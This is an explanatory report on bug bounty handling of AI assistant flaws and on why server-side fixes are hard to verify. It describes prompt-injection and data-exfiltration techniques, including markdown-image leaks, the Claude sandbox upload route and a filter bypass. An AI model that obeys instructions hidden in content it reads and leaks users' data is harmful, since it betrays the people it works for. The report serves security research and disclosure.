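# How flaws in AI assistants are reported through bug bounties, and how much vendors reveal about the fixes

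## How a flaw in an AI assistant is reported, and why its fix is hard to check

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot can read web pages and their users' emails and files, and outside researchers keep finding ways to make them leak what they have read. A researcher can often report such a flaw through a bug bounty programme, in which the vendor (the company that makes and runs the assistant) makes a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. Many vendors hire a bounty platform, a company such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne, to receive, check and forward the reports. The vendor then repairs the flaw, usually on its own computers and often with little public explanation.

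Suppose a researcher has reported a leak of this kind and, some weeks later, the report's status changes to "Resolved". On Bugcrowd, this status means that the report was valid and the vendor has fixed the flaw, according to the company's *Understanding substates*. The researcher cannot learn from the status what the vendor changed. The vendor may have redesigned the part of the assistant that opens web addresses, or it may have added a filter that catches only the exact sentence the researcher used. The old attack stops working in both cases, so the researcher sees the same result. Vendors can also be slow to confirm a fix. According to the timeline in Radware's *ShadowLeak*, OpenAI fixed a ChatGPT flaw in early August 2025 but did not acknowledge it to Radware until September 3.

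It is hard for the researcher to tell whether the fix works. Customers who give the assistant access to their mailboxes have the same problem, with less information. The vendor may have good reasons to withhold the details, since attackers also read technical explanations.

### How an assistant can leak data

A language model receives both its user's request and the email it is supposed to summarise as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from content. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in an email, a web page or a file. If the assistant follows them as if its user had given them, the attack is an indirect prompt injection.

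The attacker still has to get the private data out, a step called data exfiltration. A common method is to put the data in a web address that the assistant opens. For example, suppose Maria Lopez asks her assistant to summarise her inbox, and one email contains a hidden instruction to visit a page on the sender's server and add the user's name to the end of the address. If the assistant follows the instruction, it requests an address ending in "/hello/maria-lopez". Web servers normally log the addresses that visitors request, so the sender can find Maria's name in the log. The page can be blank or not exist at all, because the request itself contains the name. Leaking a name this way is harmless, but the same request would be a serious breach if the address ended in a line from a medical letter.

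The vendor can interrupt this sequence in several places. It can strip hidden text from emails before the model reads them, train the model to ignore such instructions, restrict which addresses the assistant may open, or make the assistant ask Maria first. Any such rule, filter or design change is called a countermeasure, and a changed attack that works despite it is called a bypass. The vendor's choice matters because training only makes the model less likely to obey, while a restriction on addresses, if it has no gaps, stops the request even when the model does obey.

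### From discovery to publication

CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, divides the handling of a flaw into six stages: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts these stages from an international standard written for ordinary software. Reports about AI assistants go through most of the same stages.

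Not every AI vendor gives researchers a way to report a flaw. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found no reporting mechanism at 96 of them, or 36%. The largest vendors do have one. OpenAI launched its bounty programme in April 2023 and engaged Bugcrowd to manage submissions and rewards (OpenAI, 2023). Researchers can also email OpenAI directly at the address in its security contact file.

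A submission on Bugcrowd describes the flaw and its possible impact, gives the steps for reproducing it and includes a proof of concept, which shows that the attack works. The submission starts with the status "New" and then goes through triage, a first check of whether the flaw can be reproduced, how severe it is and whether it is in scope. The scope is the list of flaws and products for which the programme accepts reports. On a managed programme, one of Bugcrowd's engineers does the triage, and an older Bugcrowd guide gives the expected average time as less than seven business days.

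A report that passes triage gets the status "Triaged" and goes to the vendor, which decides whether to fix the flaw. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* defines "Unresolved" to mean that the vendor accepts the flaw as valid and in need of a fix. "Informational" means that the flaw is reproducible but the vendor will not fix it, for instance because it considers the flaw minor or already has some protection in place. The vendor can also reject the report as out of scope, not reproducible or not applicable. The researcher can argue against the vendor's decision but cannot force a fix.

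Severity ratings run from P1, the most critical, to P5. Bugcrowd's standard taxonomy provides an initial rating, which the vendor can change. An earlier version of OpenAI's bounty rules left such changes to the company's "sole discretion" and promised researchers a detailed explanation of any downgrade. The rating largely determines how much the researcher is paid.

The vendor's developers then work on the fix. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, a researcher qualifies for a reward by being the first to report a previously unknown issue, provided that the issue leads to a change in code or configuration. But Bugcrowd also advises vendors to pay when they accept a report, which can be well before a fix exists, so a payment shows that the vendor took the flaw seriously but doesn't confirm that anything has changed.

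The last step is getting permission to publish. Researchers and vendors usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. On its platform, Bugcrowd requires the two sides to agree on a date and on whether the publication will be limited or full, and the researcher needs the vendor's explicit permission. If a programme states no policy, the default is no publication. OpenAI (2025) says it keeps a report confidential while work on the fix continues and agrees on a disclosure timeline once "a solution or sufficient mitigation" is in place. Government agencies also recommend coordinated disclosure. In July 2026, agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain jointly issued advice for suppliers, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*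 (2026).

### Patches and server-side fixes

CERT/CC gives the reporter one job during remediation, which is to confirm the fix. With ordinary software, such as a word processor, this is demanding, but the reporter has the material to do it because the patch must be installed on the customer's computer to work. Anyone who has kept the old version can compare it with the new one. Even without the source code, specialised tools can match up the machine instructions of both versions and identify the functions that differ. If one of those functions contains a new check, a researcher can read what it tests for and consider what it misses. Attackers can do the same, and can use what they learn against people who have not yet installed the patch.

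A server-side fix is a change that the vendor makes on its own computers, so users have no update to install or inspect. The vendor can protect all its users at once, including those who would have put off an update. In CERT/CC's scheme, the "deployer", the party that installs the fix, is often a customer, who receives an advisory and sends feedback to the vendor. With a hosted assistant, the vendor is also the deployer, so it can fix a flaw without anyone outside the company knowing. A silent fix is one that the vendor does not disclose to the reporter, its customers or the public.

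For a long time the main public catalogue of security flaws left out most fixes of this sort. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which began in 1999, gives a flaw a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that comes with a short description and often a severity score. Organisations authorised by the programme assign the numbers, and many vendors, including OpenAI and Microsoft, assign them to flaws in their own products. A 2019 rule allowed an identifier for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to act to resolve it. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the company therefore used identifiers for cloud flaws when it was asking customers to take a specific action. The reasoning was that customers did not need to know about a fix if they had nothing to install.

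That view has become less accepted. Newer rules encourage an identifier if a flaw could cause significant harm *or* requires action from others, and Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) emphasizes the "or". In it, the company committed to issuing identifiers for critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to act, and to marking them with the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google's cloud division later made a similar commitment.

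OpenAI's policy of November 2025 provides identifiers for flaws in software that the company distributes, but "generally" none for server-side issues. Most of ChatGPT runs on servers, so a researcher who reports a leak there will probably not get a catalogue entry. Customers could learn from an entry that the flaw existed and that the vendor considers it fixed. The entry would not necessarily help anyone judge the fix, because a short description of a flaw need not explain how it was fixed.

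### Why a fix in a hosted assistant is hard to check

The first obstacle is that the code is closed, as are the other parts that might have changed: the model's internal numbers, the standing instructions the vendor gives it, and the filters around it. A researcher can sometimes infer a rule by sending inputs and watching what comes back, but this is slow and the inference may be wrong.

Second, the vendor can undo or alter the change without anyone outside noticing, and the reasons may be innocent. An engineer may loosen a filter because it blocks legitimate links, or a new model may replace the one that had learned to refuse the attack. The vendor may also try a change on some accounts before extending it to the rest. A check of one version of an installed program remains valid for that version, but a check of a hosted assistant holds only for the day of the check and, strictly speaking,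 for the account that the researcher used.

The third obstacle is specific to AI. Piao and colleagues contrast traditional systems, in which people write deterministic instructions, with AI systems that work on probabilistic rules learned from data, and they consider it an open question whether a model can be "patched" at all. An assistant usually selects each piece of text partly by chance from a range of likely ones, so it may follow a hidden instruction once and fail to follow the identical instruction later. This complicates the original report, since vendors want to see the flaw for themselves (one OpenAI programme requires issues to be "consistently reproducible", as ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reported). It complicates checking the fix even more, because when an old attack fails once, the researcher cannot know whether the countermeasure stopped it or it failed by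 chance.

The obvious response is to try again, many times.

### What a run of failures shows

A retest repeats the attack and variants of it after a fix. How much does a researcher learn if the attack fails every time?

Let *p* be the chance that the attack succeeds on a single attempt after the fix. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. We want the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with such a run. The usual convention puts the limit at the value of *p* for which the run would occur only 5% of the time:

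(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical studies in which no patient has the feared side effect. For larger *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
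|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attack that still works about one time in seven would fail twenty times in a row in 5% of cases. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from a small sample that a treatment is harmless, and the same caution applies to concluding from twenty failed attempts that a flaw is fixed.

The bound is a pessimistic limit, so reading it as the best guess overstates the risk. Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that the likely risk is much nearer to zero, and they propose 2/(5*n*) as a single estimate. This gives 2% for twenty failures and about 0.13% for three hundred. A researcher with twenty failures has some reason for optimism but cannot give a customer much assurance.

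Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on how easily the attack can be repeated. An attacker who sends the same email to 100,000 mailboxes, at almost no cost, would collect data from about a thousand of them if an assistant read each email once.

Unreliable attacks are also harder to report, and their fixes are harder to confirm. If an attack succeeded every time before the fix, twenty straight failures are excellent evidence that something has changed. If it succeeded only one time in ten, twenty straight failures would happen about 12% of the time with no fix at all (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

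All of this assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful for a hosted assistant. If the vendor has only blocked the web server named in the researcher's report, every attempt that uses that server will fail for the same reason, so three hundred or even three thousand failures are in effect a single observation. A similar problem arises if the vendor has put the researcher's account in a group that receives a new filter early. Researchers can reduce the problem by using new accounts, different servers and different days, but nobody outside the vendor can be sure of having removed it.

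A more serious limit is that the calculation covers only the wording tested. In the Maria Lopez example, suppose the vendor's countermeasure is a filter that refuses to open any address containing the user's name. The researcher repeats the original attack three hundred times, it fails every time, and the 1% bound is correct for that attack. But an attacker who has the assistant write the name backwards gets past the filter on the first attempt. No number of failures with the original wording could have ruled this out, because the sample never included the bypass. A researcher can test variants, but there is no complete list of them, so the researcher can't calculate a percentage for those left untested. If the vendor had explained its rule, both the researcher and the attacker would have known at once where to look.

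The retests that platforms organise are narrower still, and they happen at the vendor's request. HackerOne's *Retesting* describes an invitation to the original reporter, who is paid a bounty for completing the task. On Bugcrowd, vendors pay extra for retesting and are limited to five retests per report. Under the rules in Bugcrowd's *Retesting*, the engineer checks only the original flaw, not bypasses or variations, and the report's status becomes "Resolved" if the original attack no longer works. Bugcrowd promised more in *Submission Retesting*, which announced an arrangement for selected customers. It said researchers could "certify a complete fix" and would have an incentive to work around the patch. A bypass can earn a further reward, but no retest from outside can certify that a fix is complete. If a flaw still reproduces after the vendor has marked it resolved, Bugcrowd treats the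 fix as bypassed and accepts the finding as a new report with the status "New".

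## What bounty programmes accept, pay for and keep confidential

A bug bounty programme's rules determine whether a report reaches the vendor's developers, how much the researcher earns and when the researcher may publish. This section focuses mainly on OpenAI's programmes on Bugcrowd because the company has changed its rules and payments several times since 2023.

### What OpenAI accepts

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty programme on April 11, 2023, it offered $200 for low-severity findings and up to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries". Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported that hundreds of people had signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours.

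As of July 2024, OpenAI's bug bounty rules covered conventional security flaws and excluded most complaints about what the model writes. Researchers could not earn a bounty for getting ChatGPT to say bad things, write malicious code or make up secrets. Running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the model executes programs, did not qualify either, because it is an intended feature. OpenAI said it excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report them through a separate form, without payment.

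The one exception, which matters a great deal for data leaks, was that a problem with the model's prompts or responses could still qualify if it had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. In the earlier example, a hidden instruction makes Maria Lopez's assistant send her name to a stranger's server. The model followed text that it should have ignored, which could be seen as a matter of model behaviour. But the assistant also opened an address that carried private data, and the researcher can prove this with a line from the server's log. A report that leads with the log has a much better claim to a bounty than a report of the same flaw that focuses on how the model responded to the hidden instruction, which might end up at the unpaid form.

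In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, which explicitly covers these attacks. It accepts issues that pose meaningful risks of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). The first issue it lists is an attack in which someone else's text takes over a victim's agent, an assistant that acts for the user, for example by operating a web browser. The attack must make the agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. Staff from both programmes triage the reports and may move them between programmes.

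Jailbreaks, in which a user uses prompts to bypass a model's restrictions, are still out of scope. OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for some jailbreaks, such as the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), where a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings.

### The 50% threshold

An attack on an agent qualifies for the safety programme only if it works at least half the time. The threshold helps a vendor that receives many reports, because its engineers can reproduce the flaw within a few attempts. It also makes the fix easier to check. If an attack worked half the time and the fix had no effect, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about one in a thousand (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). A researcher who sees ten failures can therefore be fairly sure that something has changed, at least for that wording of the attack.

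The drawback is that an unreliable attack can still be dangerous. One that works a fifth of the time falls well short of the threshold, but if it were emailed to 100,000 mailboxes, as in the earlier example, it would collect data from about 20,000 of them.

The threshold can also exclude reports of flaws that have been only partly fixed. If an attack succeeded 80% of the time and a countermeasure reduces this to 30%, a report of the remaining flaw no longer meets the requirement. OpenAI considers some flaws outside its listed categories case by case, so it might accept such a report anyway.

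OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts to use when measuring the success rate, and with a small number the result is partly luck. In a test of ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% will succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of cases. A careful researcher would run far more than ten attempts before reporting, or look for a wording that works nearly every time.

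### What OpenAI pays

OpenAI first raised its maximum reward in March 2025, from $20,000 to $100,000, as ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported. Its safety programme started a year later. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, that programme pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues if the report includes clear recommendations for dealing with them.

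OpenAI most recently raised the rewards in its security programme in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that rewards for findings rated medium or higher rose more than fourfold on average, measured at the middle of each range. The base reward for exceptional findings stayed at up to $100,000, but bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000.

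| Date | Programme | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Security | $200 to $20,000 |
| March 2025 | Security | Maximum raised to $100,000 |
| March 2026 | Safety (new) | Up to $7,500 |
| November 2026 | Security | Base of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones; up to $172,000 with bonuses |

Few researchers will receive the top reward. For someone who has found a leak in ChatGPT, it matters more which programme handles the report. The base reward can reach $30,000 if OpenAI treats the leak as a critical security flaw, but the limit published in March for safety issues is $7,500. OpenAI decides how to classify the leak and keeps discretion over the amount.

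OpenAI pays bonuses for the kinds of extra work it wants. It multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, on the grounds that a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate and fix the bug. It pays larger loyalty bonuses to researchers in the higher of its five tiers, and sets aside money for short campaigns on newly launched features. It applies the new reward ranges to reports still awaiting a reward and tops up bounties from the 30 days before the announcement.

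None of the bonuses that Pogorelec describes is for testing a fix. A bypass may earn a new bounty, but a researcher who spends a week trying variants of the attack and finds that the fix holds has nothing to submit, even though customers would like to have that evidence. A paid retest would cover some of this work, but Bugcrowd's rules show that it can be limited to the original attack.

### Permission to publish

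The July 2024 rules of OpenAI's bounty programme told researchers to "Keep vulnerability details confidential until authorized for release by OpenAI's security team". The team aimed to authorise release within 90 days of receiving a report.

The 90-day period is a target for OpenAI's own staff, and if they miss it, the researcher still has no permission to publish. This differs from the deadlines that some security researchers set for vendors, after which they publish whether or not a fix exists.

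OpenAI's newer wording is in its CVE assignment policy of November 20, 2025. OpenAI asks reporters not to "share or publicize the vulnerability details" while work on a fix continues, and in return shares the report only with "relevant partners". It promises to agree on a timeline once a fix or sufficient mitigation exists. This is friendlier than the earlier rule and ties publication to the state of the fix instead of the date of the report. But the promise includes no number of days, and OpenAI is the one that knows when the mitigation is sufficient.

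It is somewhat unclear which of the two texts applies. OpenAI stated in its 2024 bounty rules that those rules take precedence over any conflicting agreement. Its general *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated on the same day as the CVE policy, is only a few paragraphs long and sends researchers to the bounty page for detailed rules, which also suggests that the bounty rules apply. A cautious researcher would therefore wait for explicit permission, which Bugcrowd's platform rules require in any case.

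A researcher who publishes early could lose legal protection as well as the bounty. OpenAI offers "safe harbor", a form of legal protection for good-faith security research, but only for research that follows its guidelines, which include confidentiality. It also requires researchers to hand over their findings unconditionally, so a researcher who offered the details of a flaw only in exchange for a promise to explain the fix would probably be breaking the rules.

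OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows the company, in certain circumstances, to share information about a flaw it finds in another organisation's software without the vendor's consent, including with the public. There are reasonable grounds for this rule, since a vendor that ignores a report could otherwise keep the flaw secret from its customers indefinitely. The same reasoning would apply to a researcher whose report OpenAI ignored, but the bounty rules gave researchers no similar option.

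### No duty to explain the fix

OpenAI's bounty rules of July 2024 do not require it to tell researchers how it fixed a flaw. The company promised to work with researchers to understand and validate their reports, to fix confirmed flaws "in a timely manner" and to credit the first person to report a flaw that leads to a change in code or configuration. It promised a detailed explanation only when it lowers a severity rating.

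The 2025 policy adds that OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and will share news of its investigation "when there is noteworthy information to share, as appropriate". An engineer could well decide that a description of the countermeasure is noteworthy and send it to the researcher, but the policy doesn't require this.

Some flaws might be disclosed through a public advisory. OpenAI keeps a page of confirmed CVE identifiers, and each public entry links to an advisory. In many cases, the company reserves an identifier early, often while it is still working on the fix, and gives it to the researcher. But leaks that OpenAI fixes on its servers usually get no identifier, and so no advisory. The policy also rules out identifiers for "defense-in-depth fixes", which add protection behind existing layers, and it does not cover jailbreaks or hallucinations.

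This limits what researchers can reveal even when they have permission to publish. Suppose OpenAI fixes the leak in Maria's assistant and authorises the researcher to write about it. The researcher can describe the attack, say when it was reported and note when it stopped working. But unless OpenAI has chosen to explain the fix, the researcher can only guess how it works.

OpenAI pays more for reports that make a fix easier to develop, and in the safety programme the highest rewards require the researcher to recommend remedies. But OpenAI does not have to say afterwards whether it adopted them. In their study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, Piao, Woods and Li cite previous research in which bug hunters consistently named limited feedback, slow responses and disputes over severity as sources of frustration.

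### How other vendors define the scope

The same study provides the best available evidence of how typical OpenAI's rules are. Piao and colleagues compiled their list of vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories, counting each company once. They looked for each company's policy in its security contact file, on its website, on the main bounty platforms and through web searches. Among 264 vendors, they found 168 documents, some of them full bounty policies and others only a contact address with a few lines of text.

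The researchers divided each document into up to 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws, they also split the relevant passages into 422 short units and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded the same 100 units and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also used archived copies to trace how the policies had changed up to August 2025.

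Those 48 vendors are 18% of the sample. The study's figures on particular kinds of flaw come from this small group and are easy to misread. Of the 14 policies that addressed prompt injection, 10 (71%) put it in scope. If two of those 10 had excluded it, the figure would have been 57%. Jailbreaks were in scope in 3 of 11 cases (27%). Only about 4% of all 264 vendors stated that they accept reports of prompt injection.

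The counts are more interesting when set side by side, because several of the categories could describe the same leak.

| How the policy describes the flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

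An email that makes an assistant send out a line from Maria's medical letter fits any of the first four rows. Vendors were more willing to accept flaws they defined by harm, such as access to someone else's data, than flaws they defined by technique. Piao and colleagues support defining flaws by harm, arguing that a vendor should pay to fix a flaw that leaks sensitive user data whether the cause is a database error or a prompt injection.

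Eight vendors said they excluded AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact, seven because they expected the behaviour from a model, five because the problem could not be reproduced consistently, and two because it could not be patched. The last two reasons for exclusion make fixes harder to check. A vendor that considers a flaw unpatchable may still reduce it with filters or further training, but if the flaw is out of scope, the bounty programme gives researchers no financial reason to test how well that worked.

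Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors make clear how to report AI flaws. The 115 "silent" vendors have a way to receive reports but have not updated their policies for AI. The 103 "restrictive" vendors include 96 with no reporting channel and seven that explicitly refuse AI reports.

Vendors may still accept reports of AI flaws when their policies don't mention them. The policy of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did not mention AI flaws, yet the company had patched one in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code. Bugcrowd and HackerOne have also added AI categories to their submission forms, so a researcher can report an AI flaw to such a vendor without knowing whether it will qualify.

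The proactive vendors also vary. Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and offer guidance or separate rules for rating them. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The last eight, including OpenAI, send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel. That was a fair description of OpenAI in August 2025, but its Safety Bug Bounty now pays for reports of attacks on agents.

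Thirty-three programmes published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. The top reward for an AI flaw never exceeded the top reward for a conventional one.

The study covers confidentiality in less detail. Guidelines on disclosure appeared in 56% of the policies that mentioned AI and 50% of those that did not. None of the 15 elements records whether a vendor commits to explaining its fixes. The researchers could not see the scope of private programmes. They also studied only documents, and the detail in a vendor's policy may not reflect how well it treats security researchers.

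### Google pays for the consequence

Google has gone further than other vendors in separating the technique from the harm. In October 2025 it launched a dedicated reward programme for flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. Yet Google offered up to $15,000 for data exfiltration, and indirect prompt injection is one of the main ways to achieve it. These rules are consistent if Google is rewarding proof that data can be stolen and treats the injection as only the method. Google won't pay a researcher for showing only that Gemini, its assistant, obeyed a hidden instruction, but the finding could qualify if the instruction makes Gemini send a user's email to a stranger.

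Google's highest base reward was $20,000, and bonuses could raise it to $30,000. Flaws in its most important services earned the most. By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws over about two years. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, two of the company's security managers admitted in the announcement that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" under the old rules.

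Google has been unusually open about why it excludes jailbreaks. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* points out that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm to others hard to assess. Another reason is that Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide who was first when two jailbreaks with different wording may or may not be the same flaw.

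Duplicate reports are also a problem when the flaw is a data leak. If a researcher reports one prompt wording that causes the leak and a colleague reports another a week later, the vendor has to decide whether the second is a duplicate, a variant that the first fix will cover or a separate flaw. That decision is hard for a researcher to dispute without knowing what the fix covers.

Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, where a loophole requires a fix, from abuse risks, which "are often inherent to product features". For abuse risks, Google often aims to keep the feature and add protections against large-scale exploitation. An assistant that reads email and opens links is hard to place in either category, because attackers exploit the same abilities that make it useful. If a vendor classifies a leak as an abuse risk, it may count a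 countermeasure that only makes the attack rarer as a success.

### A Claude report closed within an hour

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes on the blog Embrace The Red, faced this uncertainty in October 2025 after finding a way to get private data out of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic was one of the nine vendors in Piao and colleagues' most supportive group, so its written rules were better than most.

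Claude can run programs in a sandbox, and Anthropic had recently allowed those programs to use the internet. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited them to a short list of approved addresses, mainly services from which programmers download software. Despite the name, the list also included Anthropic's programming interface, through which customers can upload files to their accounts.

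This interface identifies an account by a secret key sent with each request. Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that an attacker could hide instructions in a document, along with the key to the attacker's own account. When a user asked Claude to analyse the document, Claude would collect private data, save it to a file and upload the file to the attacker's account. In the demonstration, the data came from the user's previous conversation with Claude. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, and every request went to an approved address.

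The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt. Claude then refused the hidden instructions for some time, treating the visible key as suspicious, until Rehberger changed the wording. Anthropic's programme is separate from OpenAI's, but the episode shows a difficulty with any threshold like OpenAI's 50% rule, because the success rate depended on the wording even though the flaw in the list of addresses stayed the same.

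Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne on October 25, 2025. One hour later he received a reply closing the report as "explicitly out of scope" on the grounds that it was a model safety issue. He disagreed, arguing that the default network setting was a security vulnerability because safety "protects you from accidents" while security "protects you from adversaries".

Rehberger's argument is strong. Claude's tendency to follow instructions hidden in the document is a problem of model behaviour and may be impossible to eliminate, but the approved list is an ordinary configuration setting that Anthropic can change without retraining anything. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This would stop the upload even if Claude followed every hidden instruction.

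After the report was closed, Rehberger published his findings but withheld the exact attack text. On October 30 he updated the post to say Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration flaws of this sort are in scope and that the report should not have been closed. Anthropic attributed the mistake to a problem in its process. SecurityWeek also reported that the company contacted him after he published.

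Apparently the written scope had covered the flaw all along, and someone misapplied it at triage. Rehberger already had an established blog where he could object. A less well-known researcher might have accepted the answer, and Anthropic could have remained unaware of a serious leak. It is hard to know how often this happens, since researchers who give up usually leave no public record.

The route stayed open for some time after the report was accepted. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a version of Claude that works with the files on a user's computer. The security company PromptArmor soon showed that a malicious document could make Cowork upload confidential files to an attacker's account through the same interface. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, PromptArmor said it published the attack to show users the danger, because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and advised them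 to avoid granting access to sensitive files. On January 14, more than eleven weeks after Rehberger's report, Willison (2026) drew attention to the attack in a piece also titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

Two days later, Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, described the original flaw as "unremediated" and reported that Anthropic was deploying updates to restrict file access in Cowork. Restricting file access would reduce what an attacker can take. A customer would also need to know whether Anthropic had limited where the data can go, as Rehberger proposed, because otherwise any file Claude is still allowed to read could leave by the same route.

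In another Claude leak, from the summer of 2026, an attacker's web page offered Claude a set of alphabetical links, and Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by choosing which ones to follow. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic paid no bounty because it said it had already found the flaw internally. Outside researchers cannot check what the vendor's staff knew and when. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping Claude's page-fetching tool from following links it finds inside fetched pages. Researchers can test this fix by putting a harmless link on a test page and seeing whether Claude still opens it.

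## ChatGPT's image leak and a link check with unpublished rules, 2023 to 2025

In the Maria Lopez example, the assistant itself opened the address that carried her data. In 2023, ChatGPT could leak a conversation through a request that the user's browser sent instead.

ChatGPT writes its replies in markdown, a notation that uses symbols to mark headings, links and images. To show an image, the model writes the image's address and the browser fetches the picture from there. Suppose Maria asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to end the reply with an image from the attacker's server and to add a summary of the conversation to the image's address. The browser requests the image as soon as the reply appears, so the summary ends up in the server's log. Maria doesn't have to click anything, and she won't notice the image if it is a single invisible pixel.

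Roman Samoilenko found this leak in late March 2023. Johann Rehberger, who later reported the Claude flaw, found it independently a few days later and reported it to OpenAI on April 9, two days before the company launched its bounty programme. The leak was public by April 14, when Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023) drew attention to Samoilenko's account. According to Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023), OpenAI told him that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes. He later summarised the triage decision as "won't fix" in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*.

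Displaying images is indeed a feature, but a vendor can keep it and still limit where the images come from.

### Microsoft's readable rule

Rehberger reported the same flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat on April 8, 2023. Microsoft fixed it with a content security policy, which is a list, sent to the browser with the page, of the servers from which the page may load images and other material. The browser blocks all other servers, so if a hidden instruction makes the model write an image address on the attacker's server, the browser doesn't request the image. Anyone can read the policy with a browser's built-in developer tools.

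Bing Chat's policy allowed images from four servers, all Bing's own. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* dates the fix to June 15, when Microsoft notified Rehberger. However, Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, written almost three years later, dates it to May. Both could be right if Microsoft introduced the policy some weeks before telling him.

Rehberger repeated his old attacks and they failed. The failures alone would have been weak evidence of a fix, because Bing Chat also seemed to have blacklisted his test domain. But Rehberger could also read the policy, which showed that the browser would block other attackers' servers too. He still didn't know the full details of the fix and thought Microsoft might have made further changes.

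Anthropic fixed the leak in Claude differently, by displaying an image only after the user clicks "Show Image". Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* reports that this fix came within two weeks of Rehberger's report in July 2023. Users can see this rule at work, though they may still click and load a malicious image. Rehberger's conference slides, Embrace The Red's *HackSpaceCon New Important Instructions*, show that six of seven products had fixes in November 2023, while ChatGPT was still marked "won't fix".

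### OpenAI introduces url_safe

That November, OpenAI began letting customers build custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. Rehberger made one that offered to play tic-tac-toe, asked for the player's email address and password, and sent the answers to his server through a hidden image. He reported it on November 13. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up questions, according to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*. A similar report by joe-b-security, described in *Navigating the Hidden Risks of Custom GPT Configurations* (2023), was also closed on Bugcrowd, on the grounds that it concerned model safety.

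Rehberger published his demonstration on December 12, and he noticed the following week that OpenAI had begun to block the leak, SecurityWeek reported. The timing suggests that publicity helped, though OpenAI may already have been working on the change.

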